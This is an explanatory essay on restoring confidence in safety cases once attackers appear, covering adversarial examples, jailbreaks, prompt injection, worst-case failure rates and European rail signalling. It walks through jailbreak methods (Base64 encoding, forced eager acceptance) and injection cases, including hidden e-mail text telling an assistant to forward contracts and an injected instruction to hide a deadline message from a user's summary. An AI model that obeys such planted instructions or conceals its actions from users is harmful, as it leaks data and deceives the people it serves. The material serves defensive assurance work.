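# Re-assuring AI systems against attack when they were first validated for cooperative use

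## What is assumed when a system is validated for cooperative use

Re-assurance means restoring justified confidence in a system after an assumption behind its first approval has failed. Here, the assumption is that nobody is trying to make the system fail. Regulators and companies have approved aircraft electronics, factory controllers, image classifiers and language models on that assumption, often for good reasons at the time, and attackers arrived later. The original approval was given in good faith but covers only use without attackers, so the owner has to decide how much of it still applies.

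Validating a system means checking, by testing and analysis, that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. Certification is a formal finding, usually by a regulator or an accredited body, that a product meets a stated set of rules. A company can validate a product that nobody certifies, as happens with most office software.

In high-hazard industries, approval often rests on a safety case. The practice grew out of disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The safety consultancy Adelard divides a safety case into claims about the system, evidence, and the argument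 that connects the evidence to the claims. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) traces this structure to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who used the word "warrant" for whatever justifies the step from evidence to claim.

Suppose a company builds an office assistant on a language model. The assistant summarises and files documents, drafts replies, and can send messages on behalf of staff. Before release, the company tests it on 10,000 of the company's own documents and sees no harmful actions. The claim is that the assistant is acceptably safe for staff to use on company documents. The evidence is the 10,000 clean runs. The argument is that staff will give it documents much like these, so it should behave much as it did in the tests. This is a reasonable small safety case, but it does not consider attackers.

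To account for attackers, the company would need a threat model, which states who might attack, what they want, and what access, knowledge and resources they have. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a paper on attacks against image classifiers, divides this into goals, capabilities and knowledge, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on AI in much the same way. Knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker has the model's weights (the numbers set by training), to "black-box", where the attacker knows almost nothing about the system's internals. It is easy to underestimate what attackers know. In *Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher assumed expert attackers when they analysed a self-driving research vehicle, because once a car is on sale anyone can buy one and practise on it. A threat model is also needed to interpret security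 figures such as the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that rates from different threat models can't be compared directly because they measure different risks.

### Three forms of the benign-input assumption

Even a system validated for cooperative use has a threat model, usually an unwritten one with no attackers in it. Bloomfield and colleagues call this a "benevolent threat model". The benign-input assumption is the premise, stated or unstated, that nobody chooses a system's inputs to make it fail.

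Sometimes a standard states the assumption of cooperative use explicitly. One example is IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems in industry. The first edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), excludes from its scope precautions against unauthorised people who might harm the safety functions. The 2010 edition requires analysts to consider "malevolent or unauthorised action" when they look for hazards, and to analyse security threats if they judge such action reasonably foreseeable. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a book chapter that examines the clauses one by one, finds that the newer edition still requires no specific protective measure. Two controllers, one approved in 2005 and one in 2015, may therefore both be certified to IEC 61508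 under different assumptions about attack.

Other industries have similar clauses. For cars with automated functions, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers hazards that arise when sensors or algorithms fall short of their task, and excludes cybersecurity threats. In aviation, RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018), guidance from a US standards body, states that existing safety processes "have not had to consider intentional disruption". The OPC Foundation, an industry group that publishes communication standards for factory equipment, leaves security out of the compliance tests for its safety protocol. It assumes that the underlying layers already provide security, and requires a threat analysis of the finished installation instead. This division of labour works as long as somebody does the security work and the buyer does not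 mistake a safety certificate for a security one.

The sampling, not a written rule, kept attackers out of the office assistant's tests. All 10,000 documents came from colleagues who wanted other colleagues to understand them, so the clean result applies only to documents of that origin. A larger sample from the same source would make the estimate more precise, but it would still cover only those documents. This form of the assumption is harder to find than a written exclusion because nobody decided on it and no record of it exists.

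Isolation is another common reason for ignoring attackers, since outsiders who cannot reach a system cannot choose its inputs. Plant engineers have long relied on the "air gap", the absence of any connection between a control network and other computers. Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the air gap is often a myth, because builders of safety systems use commodity hardware, ordinary network equipment and standard protocols. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* retells cases that the London policy institute Chatham House collected from nuclear power plants. Operators charged their phones from USB ports in the control room. In 1992, malware spread from a maintenance contractor's infected computer to a control system over a private network link. In 2010, the Stuxnet malware reached a closely guarded centrifuge facility in Iran, supposedly on a USB stick that an employee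 had picked up and plugged in. Isolation still keeps most attackers out, but somebody has to keep checking that a particular site is in fact isolated.

### What sets an adversary apart

An attack differs from a very unusual input in how often it can occur. Rare inputs occur at a rate unrelated to the system's weaknesses, whereas an attacker who has found a weakness can exploit it every day. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* gives the example of a chemical reactor whose designers expect, from experience, that it will overheat at most once a year. An intruder who overheats it daily may wear it out so much faster that the safety analysis no longer holds, even though the designers had foreseen this kind of overheating. The intruder could also block the temperature sensors that trigger the shutdown, causing two failures at once that would seldom coincide by chance.

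ISO's road-vehicle standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. A careless driver who trusts the automation too much still wants to arrive safely and makes mistakes that designers can list from experience, whereas an adversary looks at the safeguards against those mistakes and finds a way around them.

The hardest case is a change in the data, because an attack also shows up as data unlike the training data. NIST defines out-of-distribution data as data from a different time, and possibly from different conditions or a different environment, than the data used for training, a definition that does not require an opponent. *"In vivo" spam filtering*, a paper addressed to data-mining researchers, describes both ordinary drift and attack in a single stream of mail. Spam drifts as products and scams come into fashion. It also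 changes because spammers distort the text that filters look for, to try to make their messages indistinguishable from legitimate ones. The paper adds that most data miners deploy their results without expecting the environment to react.

A little notation makes the difference exact. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) treats the matter as a game in which the learner moves first and the adversary replies after seeing the classifier. Write $w$ for the classifier's parameters, $a$ for the adversary's choice of data, $L$ for the learner's loss, and $A(w)$ for the set of replies that suit the adversary best. The learner then solves

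$$\min_{w} \; \max_{a \in A(w)} L(w, a).$$

The maximum is the "pessimistic" part because the learner plans for the most damaging reply when several suit the adversary equally well. The $w$ inside $A(w)$ matters most because it makes the adversary's data depend on the classifier. Under ordinary drift, the data change over time, but they would have changed in the same way whatever classifier was in use. So one can ask of any troublesome input whether it would have been different if the system had had different weaknesses.

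### Three attacks on AI models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term for images they had changed too little for a person to notice and that image classifiers then got wrong. The method is a search. For an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values, a classifier $f$ and a chosen wrong label $l$, find the smallest change $r$ that does the job:

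$$\min_{r} \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

An approximate solution was enough for Szegedy and colleagues to fool every network they tried, on every image they tried. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes averaging about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable but still left accuracy at 51%. They describe the altered images as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits, and suggest this is why such inputs almost never appear in test sets, though they say they do not know how common the pockets are. Some of the altered images also fooled other networks trained on different data, so an attacker may not need access to the target. The problem is not confined to the networks of 2013, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial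 Perturbations* (2026) shows.

A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it do what its developer meant it to refuse. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) records that users of ChatGPT began reporting jailbreaks shortly after its release in late 2022. Jailbreaks draw out something the model is able to do, whereas adversarial examples cause errors, and *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) takes this as the main difference between them. It attributes jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. First, developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict, for instance by telling the model to open its answer with an eager acceptance. Second, safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs than the general training before it. The models of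 early 2023 could read Base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits, and would answer requests in that form that they refused in plain English. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 answered disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, which was a real improvement in ordinary use, but Wei and colleagues still found attacks that worked on every request they took from the developers' own adversarial tests.

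In a prompt injection attack, someone inserts instructions into material that a language model reads, aiming to override those of a more trusted party, such as the application's designer or its user. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack a day after Riley Goodside posted examples of it. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore those directions and print a taunt, which the model did. NIST attributes the flaw to language models receiving instructions and data in one channel, which lets whoever controls the data insert instructions. In Goodside's examples, the attacker and the user were the same person. Greshake and colleagues separated the two roles in what they called indirect prompt injection. They planted instructions in web pages and other material that someone else's AI application would later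 retrieve, so that the model acted against a user who had done nothing unusual.

### How adversaries appear

The owner may expose the system to attackers by connecting it to outsiders. In September 2022 a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Willison describes the many prompt injections that followed, including one that made the bot threaten to overthrow the president. The owner decides whether and when to make such a connection, and so can review the safety case first.

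Somebody may also gain a motive to attack while the system and its connections stay the same, so the owner's change log will not record the new threat. The system's success can be enough to create that motive, since few people bother to fool a filter that nobody relies on. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the contents of a safety device, such as its control algorithms or "recipes", may be valuable in themselves and make it a target.

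An attack may also be newly invented, or become easier and cheaper to carry out. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was already open to adversarial examples when Szegedy and colleagues described them in 2013, so only people's knowledge had changed. Cost matters as much as novelty, because a threat model that rules out an attack as beyond attackers' means goes out of date when the cost falls. Greshake and colleagues note that prompt injection takes less technical skill and money than earlier attacks on machine learning, and almost no knowledge of the model. Bloomfield and colleagues expect protective measures on long-lived equipment to weaken as attackers improve, perhaps enough to shorten its service life.

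### The office assistant and the outside e-mail

The company now lets its assistant read e-mail from strangers and act on it. The model is the same, but anyone who knows an employee's address can now write text that the assistant will read. Greshake and colleagues listed this route in 2023, describing an assistant that reads e-mail, has access to personal data and can send e-mail of its own. An attacker might send what looks like a query about an invoice and add, in white text on a white background, an instruction to forward last quarter's contracts to an outside address.

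The assistant did nothing harmful on 10,000 documents by colleagues, and that result is still true. But the argument connecting it to the safety claim no longer holds, because the new documents were written for different reasons. The company could patch the safety case by adding or replacing some claims and evidence, such as a filter on incoming mail and tests of the filter, while keeping the top claim and the main lines of argument. It could rebuild the case by restating the top claim or its context to include hostile senders, arguing for it afresh, and reusing the 10,000 tests only where they still apply. Or it could restrict the assistant, letting it summarise strangers' mail but not send anything in response. To choose sensibly, the company has to know how far the first approval still supports using the assistant, and what would restore that support.

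## Why a low failure rate in ordinary use does not bound the risk from attack

The company's 10,000 clean runs measure roughly how often the assistant misbehaves on a random document written by a colleague. An attacker can choose the document, so the risk under attack depends on the worst one that somebody could write. The assistant could fail badly on that document even if it almost never misbehaves on ordinary ones.

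### From an average to a worst case

The definitions are simplest for image classifiers. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, set the two quantities side by side. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of ordinary images $x$ with their correct labels $y$, and let $f$ be the classifier. The natural error is the chance that $f$ mislabels a random image:

$$\mathcal{R}(f;\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,f(x) \neq y\,].$$

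Now suppose an attacker may alter the image by a distance of up to $\gamma$, and write $B_\gamma(x)$ for all the images within that distance of $x$. The adversarial error is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{Adv},\gamma}(f;\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,\exists\, z \in B_\gamma(x) : f(z) \neq y\,].$$

The formula still averages over starting images $x$, but for each one it uses the worst nearby version $z$. A single bad $z$ therefore makes $x$ count as a failure, however rarely that $z$ would occur in ordinary use.

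A classifier with zero error in ordinary use can still have a high error rate under attack. Sanyal and colleagues describe an artificial example of a classifier that is right everywhere except exactly at the mislabeled points in its training data. New images almost never land on those points, so ordinary tests find no errors. But if most of the data lie close to such a point, an attacker can make the classifier get most images wrong by altering them slightly.

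Real classifiers show nearly as large a gap. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reports both standard accuracy (on unaltered images) and robust accuracy (under attack). Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. The attacks come mainly from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one, because a better attack might exist.

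In an April 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, an undefended model gets 94.78% of ordinary images right and 0.0% under attack. The top entry, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), used adversarial training, or training on attacked images, and still fails on about a quarter of the images under attack. Progress on this benchmark has also slowed, and Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that its newest model dates from 2024.

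| Image set | Model | Limit per pixel value | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10 | Best entry | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Best entry | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | RobustBench |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes) | Best entry | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |

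Three CIFAR-10 entries have standard accuracies of 93.68%, 93.69% and 93.79%, but their robust accuracies are 73.71%, 63.89% and 0.26%, respectively. A buyer with only the ordinary test results could not have predicted these differences in robustness.

E-mail has no obvious counterpart to a small change in pixel values, since an attacker can write whatever text he or she likes. A language model may also respond differently to the same text on different occasions. So let $p(x)$ be the probability that the assistant does something harmful when it reads document $x$. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability. If $S$ is the set of messages an attacker could send, the company has estimated the quantity on the left and now needs the one on the right:

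$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,p(x)\,] \qquad\qquad \max_{x \in S}\, p(x).$$

If one document in ten million triggers a harmful action every time, and the rest never do, the average failure rate is 0.00001%, but the maximum for a single document is 100%.

### What 10,000 clean runs establish

Suppose the assistant's true failure rate on colleagues' documents is $q$. Then $n$ independent random tests all come out clean with probability $(1-q)^n$. To find the largest $q$ that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that probability to 5% and solve:

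$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With $n = 10{,}000$, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03%. This result is useful but weaker than "no failures" suggests, because at a rate of 0.03%, a company that processes a million documents a year would see 300 harmful actions without any attacker. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day.

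The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. The technology news site VentureBeat gives an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts, which by the $3/n$ rule puts its success rate there below about 1.5%. That bound did not apply when the model worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no added safeguards, where a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

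Tests made up entirely of attacks have the same limitation. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 2.3%, but only for similar scenarios and similar attackers. Willison (2026) was unwilling to infer much from 6,000 failed attacks on an assistant, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through. The rule would give a bound of 0.05% there, but it would apply only to the people who happened to try.

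### Repeated tries

An attacker can usually try again. If an attack works with probability $p$ on each try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has a $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. A 99% block rate therefore offers little protection if messages are free to send and an attacker needs only one success to steal the contracts.

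Independence is a strong assumption, and published measurements allow a rough check. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces success rates after one and 15 attempts on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan figures for an older model at up to 100 attempts. The table compares these figures, and VentureBeat's for the graphical interface, with the formula's predictions from the one-attempt rate.

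| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% | Schneier |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% | VentureBeat |

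The formula overestimates the attacker's success every time, probably because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose half of all scenarios are immune and attacks on the other half work 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but after 100 tries the attacker has succeeded in only about 43% of scenarios instead of 63%, because more tries don't help with the immune half. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than independent tries, however, so the formula is not a safe upper limit. In every row, repeated tries still multiplied the attacker's chances, by a factor of ten for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it includes.

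In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the participants were not running out of attacks that worked. They had the unusual advantages of seeing the conversation so far and knowing exactly which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues do not treat their rates as estimates of how often attacks succeed in the real world.

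### Two safeguards and one input

Engineers often reach very low failure rates by combining two protections. Suppose the company puts a filter in front of the assistant, and that the filter and the assistant each mishandle one document in 10,000. Write $A$ for a failure of the filter and $B$ for a failure of the assistant. Then

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A).$$

If the failures are independent, $P(B \mid A)$ is also one in 10,000 and the product is one in 100 million. By the $3/n$ rule, the company would need about 300 million clean runs to show this directly, so in practice the claim depends on independence. If the assistant fails on one in ten of the documents that get past the filter, the combined rate is one in 100,000, a thousand times higher. If every document that fools the filter also fools the assistant, the second safeguard adds nothing. An attacker can also reuse such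 a document, so the system can fail more often than the original one in 10,000.

An input that fools one AI model can also fool another, which researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues showed this with altered images in 2013. RobustBench includes a clear case with two related models, one built on top of the other. The later model kept 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but its accuracy fell to 64.20% when the evaluation added attacks computed on the earlier model.

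Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that carried over to several language model families and worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios. They caution that transfer between models may look stronger than it is, because participants could adapt what had worked on one model for use on others. They also published 95 attacks that succeeded against the open model Qwen but did not work on any of the closed models. A second model can therefore help, but its owner has to attack the two together to find out how much, because their separate failure rates do not show this.

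A human reviewer is not fully independent of the model either. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best classifier, and estimated that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of attacked images. They regard these as invalid test images, not human mistakes, and conclude that nobody should expect robust accuracy much above 90% on this benchmark. For a safety case, the practical effect is similar to that of a human mistake, since a reviewer would not have restored the original label. They also cite earlier work in which images made to attack a hardened network fooled people more easily.

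The person most likely to notice an attack on an office assistant is the user who reads its reply. In most scenarios of the 2026 competition, an attack counted as successful only if the reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a marketing e-mail contained an injected instruction to mark another message, about a critical deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack succeeded, the assistant did this and gave the user an ordinary-looking summary, so a single text defeated both the model and the person checking it.

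### How near the errors are

Even when errors are rare, an attacker may need to change an input only slightly to reach one. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses a classical theorem to show this for images with random noise.

Take an image with $n$ pixel values and add independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each value. Let $E$ be the set of images that the classifier gets wrong, and let $p$, below one half, be the probability that the noisy image lands in $E$. Start with the simplest case, where a flat boundary separates $E$ from everything else. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. For it to cross the boundary with probability $p$, the boundary must lie at distance

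$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

from the original image, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. (The minus sign makes the distance positive, because $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is negative when $p$ is below one half.) Half of the noisy images move towards the boundary and half move away, so half of them end up within that distance of an error.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends this to error sets of any shape. The set with a flat boundary lies furthest from the noisy images of all sets with probability $p$. So for any classifier, at least half of the noisy images lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ of an error.

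With an error rate of $p = 10^{-6}$, half of the noisy images lie within 4.75$\sigma$ of an error, and with $p = 10^{-9}$, half lie within 6.0$\sigma$. Making errors a thousand times rarer therefore moves them only about a quarter further away. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so typical noise on it has length $\sigma\sqrt{n} \approx 388\sigma$, about 80 times the distance to an error at $p = 10^{-6}$. Random noise spreads this length over 150,528 directions, with only about $\sigma$ in each, whereas an attacker can put the whole change into the one direction that leads to an error.

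The theorem is limited to noisy images, while an attacker normally starts from a clean one. To test clean images, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a model got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then searched for the nearest error by repeatedly adjusting the image in the direction that most increased the model's loss. For most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the nearest errors were about as close as expected for a flat boundary. Adversarial training moved them further away. One model for handwritten digits was an exception, since it resisted small changes well but did worse than an ordinary model on noisy images.

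The $p$ in the formula is also an error rate on noisy images, which a test on ordinary photographs does not measure. This rate is often far above one in a million. A CIFAR-10 model that Ford and colleagues trained on images with added noise ($\sigma = 0.15$) still misclassified 22.5% of test images with the same level of noise.

An attacker may not be able to find a nearby error even when one exists. The inequality does not show which direction to search in, and finding the nearest error exactly is computationally intractable in general. The searches by Ford and colleagues worked well, but they used the model's weights. An attacker with a few hundred queries and no access to the weights might fail. The same geometry can also help the defender, as in randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input. None of this applies directly to the text of an e-mail, which has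 no pixel values to add noise to.

### Is ordinary testing then worthless?

It would be if every input came from an attacker, but most of the office assistant's mail will still come from people who want nothing more than an answer. Suppose a fraction $a$ of incoming documents is hostile, attacks succeed at rate $s$, and the assistant fails on ordinary documents at rate $q$. Its overall failure rate is then

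$$(1-a)\,q + a\,s.$$

The 10,000 runs put an upper bound of 0.03% on $q$, the accidental failure rate, for colleagues' documents, and a fresh sample of harmless outside mail could give a similar bound for strangers' documents. Neither measures $a$, the share of documents that are hostile, or $s$, the share of attacks that work. If $a$ is 1% and $s$ is 2%, attacks add 0.02 percentage points to the failure rate, which is comparable to the bound on $q$. But the attacker can raise $a$ by sending more mail and $s$ by writing better attacks, and will aim for the most damaging actions. The company still needs the evidence about $q$, because an assistant that often misfiles honest invoices is useless even if it resists attack well.

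Developers can also learn more from ordinary tests than the number of failures. Jones and colleagues estimate $p(x)$ for each test query, for example by sampling many answers to it, then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and the simulated adversaries did not adapt to the model. It therefore helps developers forecast risk over a larger number of queries, but does not address the change when queries come from attackers instead of ordinary users.

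Old results are also the baseline for judging any repair. If the company retrains the assistant or adds a filter, it can run the same 10,000 documents again and see how much performance has dropped. The drop can be large and appear in unexpected places. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made one model more resistant to small attacks but reduced its accuracy on images with severely altered contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. Bunzel complains that papers on robust models almost never report how an undefended model performs, so a reader who sees 84% accuracy cannot tell whether the defence lowered it by two points or ten. A company that has kept its original tests can make that comparison.

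Random tests can also sometimes expose a bad defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The inventors could easily have run that check before publication. A poor result in noise is grounds for suspicion but not proof, because one handwritten-digit model did badly in noise and still resisted small attacks. Defences that do well in noise still need to be tested against an attacker.

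## What happens to each claim in an existing safety case

Once attackers appear, the owner has to check the claims and inferences in a safety case as well as the test results. The office assistant's case is small enough to check at a glance. The case for a medical device or a signalling system contains many claims that support one another, and some of them may depend on an unstated assumption that inputs are benign.

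In 2013, Bloomfield and colleagues took an outline safety case for a device such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. They dropped the assumption that nobody would attack the device, then asked whether each claim had to change, whether its argument needed more support, and whether the evidence needed different treatment. The hazards stayed the same, because an overdose harms the patient equally whether a worn part or an intruder causes it. But a hazard may be more likely to lead to an accident when somebody is trying to cause one.

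### The claims in order

The top claim is that the deployed device delivers its service acceptably, which includes being safe and usable. This claim can keep its wording, but it needs an explicit threat model, because safety cases often leave the environment implicit. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest adding a claim about resilience, the ability to adapt and recover, because some attacks will be unexpected.

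They add two claims near the top. The first, confidentiality, requires the device not to leak information that makes a successful attack much more likely, and to protect information that is valuable in itself. Bloomfield and colleagues noted in a 2017 follow-up that even a device's identity can be sensitive, because someone who identifies it over the internet may be able to find its specific weaknesses. The second claim is that the device does not help anyone attack it or other systems. An intruder could use a pump to reach the rest of a hospital's network while the pump gave every dose correctly, and the original case would not count that as a failure.

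The case then splits the top claim in two. The claim that the device is acceptable now keeps its wording. The claim that it will stay acceptable needs a wider argument, because the original covered only benign events, such as component failures and changes in the environment. Bloomfield and colleagues add malicious events, with a new claim that these will be detected and responded to. The 2017 follow-up gives cryptographic hash functions, which software uses to check that nobody has altered a file, as an example of protective measures that decay over time. It also cites a principle that a system's security should not depend on anything hard to change. This principle could have far-reaching effects on how engineers design safety systems.

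The claims about configuration and training keep their wording but need more detailed support. Configuration may need more independent checking and tighter control over who can use the consoles. Training has to cover security awareness and any changes in how people use the device. The owner can base the argument for the configuration claim on measures that Bloomfield and colleagues list from a NIST catalogue of security controls, such as giving each account only the access it needs.

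The supply-chain claim is that the delivered device is equivalent to the evaluated one. Its wording does not change, but it becomes much more important because an attacker might tamper with the device or the evidence about it.

The claim that the device has the right safety properties widens to include security properties, and the two can conflict. A password on a pump keeps strangers out but may delay a nurse in an emergency. In 2016, Bloomfield and colleagues pointed out another conflict in the many industrial systems that stop when something goes wrong. Stopping is usually safe, but it makes it relatively easy for an attacker to shut down the service. Under UK safety practice, owners should also reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". Bloomfield and colleagues expect this to be difficult to show for security risks, presumably because nobody has a reliable figure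 for the chance of an attack.

The last two claims are about vulnerabilities and design. The original case covered weaknesses in the product, but the new one must also cover weaknesses in the product's life cycle and in the organisations that make and assess it. The design must include security controls and reduce the risks of deployment, for instance by changing how users interact with the device. Each new control adds functions that the safety case must cover.

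The claims about service, present acceptability, configuration, training and supply chain keep their wording. The claims about the future, safety properties, vulnerabilities and design become broader, and the claims about malicious events, confidentiality and attacks on others are new. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that "a significant portion" of the case must address security explicitly, sometimes with substantial changes to the design. They worked on an outline, without evidence from a real device, and don't say how large that portion is. Their example shows that a claim can need a lot of work even if its wording stays the same.

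### Eight steps for reassessing the risk

To find out what the new claims should contain, the owner needs a new risk assessment. Bloomfield and colleagues designed one for systems that already have a safety case. It has eight steps, which assessors can repeat as they learn more:

1. Describe the system, its surroundings and its assets, agree on the scope, and collect existing analyses, including the safety case.
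2. Identify possible attackers and outline what they might do.
3. Adjust the models of the system so that they have the right level of detail for those threats.
4. Make a preliminary analysis of consequences, weaknesses and existing protections, noting what is uncertain.
5. Work out specific attack scenarios, concentrating on severe consequences and on differences from the existing system.
6. Match attackers to scenarios and rank the possible consequences by risk.
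7. Review the layers of defence, test how sensitive the results are to uncertain assumptions, and choose further protections.
8. Report the results to each audience in the detail it needs.

The assessors develop the new safety case alongside these steps. Steps 5 and 6 focus on differences from the existing system, so the assessors can reuse much of the earlier analysis.

Assessors also have to judge whether a reported attack is realistic. In 2013, Hugo Teso used a flight simulator to support a claim that an Android phone could hijack an aircraft. Bloomfield and colleagues argued in 2016 that a proper safety case would help rebut the claim, because analysing the models would show that the simulation did not represent certified flight systems.

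Guidance from the University of York on autonomous systems adapts a similar risk assessment to products whose developers build the functions first and add assurance and security later. It warns that this order makes the safety case particularly challenging, and recommends that developers disclose the order and assess whether they can add security later.

### European rail signalling

*The risk assessment of ERTMS-based railway systems from a cyber security perspective* (Bloomfield, Bendele and colleagues, 2016) describes about five years of work on the European Railway Traffic Management System (ERTMS), a standard signalling and train control system meant to replace Europe's many national ones. Great Britain planned to introduce ERTMS while also replacing about 800 small signal boxes with a few regional control centres, which would make the railway depend more on its networks.

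The team began with the written specifications. For each component, they asked what would happen if it wrongly trusted another component, and developed seven attack scenarios from the answers. They graded each scenario on factors including the access and skill it required, the scale of its effects and the difficulty of preventing it. They did not combine the grades into one score, because they thought government and industry should decide how much each factor matters. Broadly, remote attacks needed little sophistication and could spread widely but were relatively easy to prevent, while attacks that required local access were harder to prevent but affected less of the railway. The scenarios also helped to persuade railway managers, for whom the attacks "became real rather than theoretical and abstract".

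Next, the team assessed the risk to a national railway. They rated attackers from A (someone without access who runs other people's scripts) to E (an expert who can build new tools, coordinate several attacks and influence expert insiders). Then they used fault trees, diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to its possible causes, for two events: a train moving when it is unsafe to move, and a train not moving when it is safe to move.

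One important weakness was the assumption that the communications network was closed to outsiders. The network had the lowest safety rating, although it carried messages between signalling equipment with the highest. Whether an attack through the network could kill people depended mainly on the protections built into the equipment at each end, and those depended on whether its designers had assumed the network was closed. If they had always treated the network as untrusted and protected the equipment accordingly, a successful attacker would need to be at least an expert (level D), rather than someone with a basic understanding of security engineering (level C). These estimates are rough because the team analysed a generic design before Britain had settled the details.

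The other serious attacks that needed little capability involved the data used to configure signalling equipment. The team rated the lowest capability needed as level B, meaning someone with physical access, though they thought this might be too pessimistic. The configuration claim had kept its wording in the 2013 example, so an owner who looked only for claims that needed rewriting could have missed this problem.

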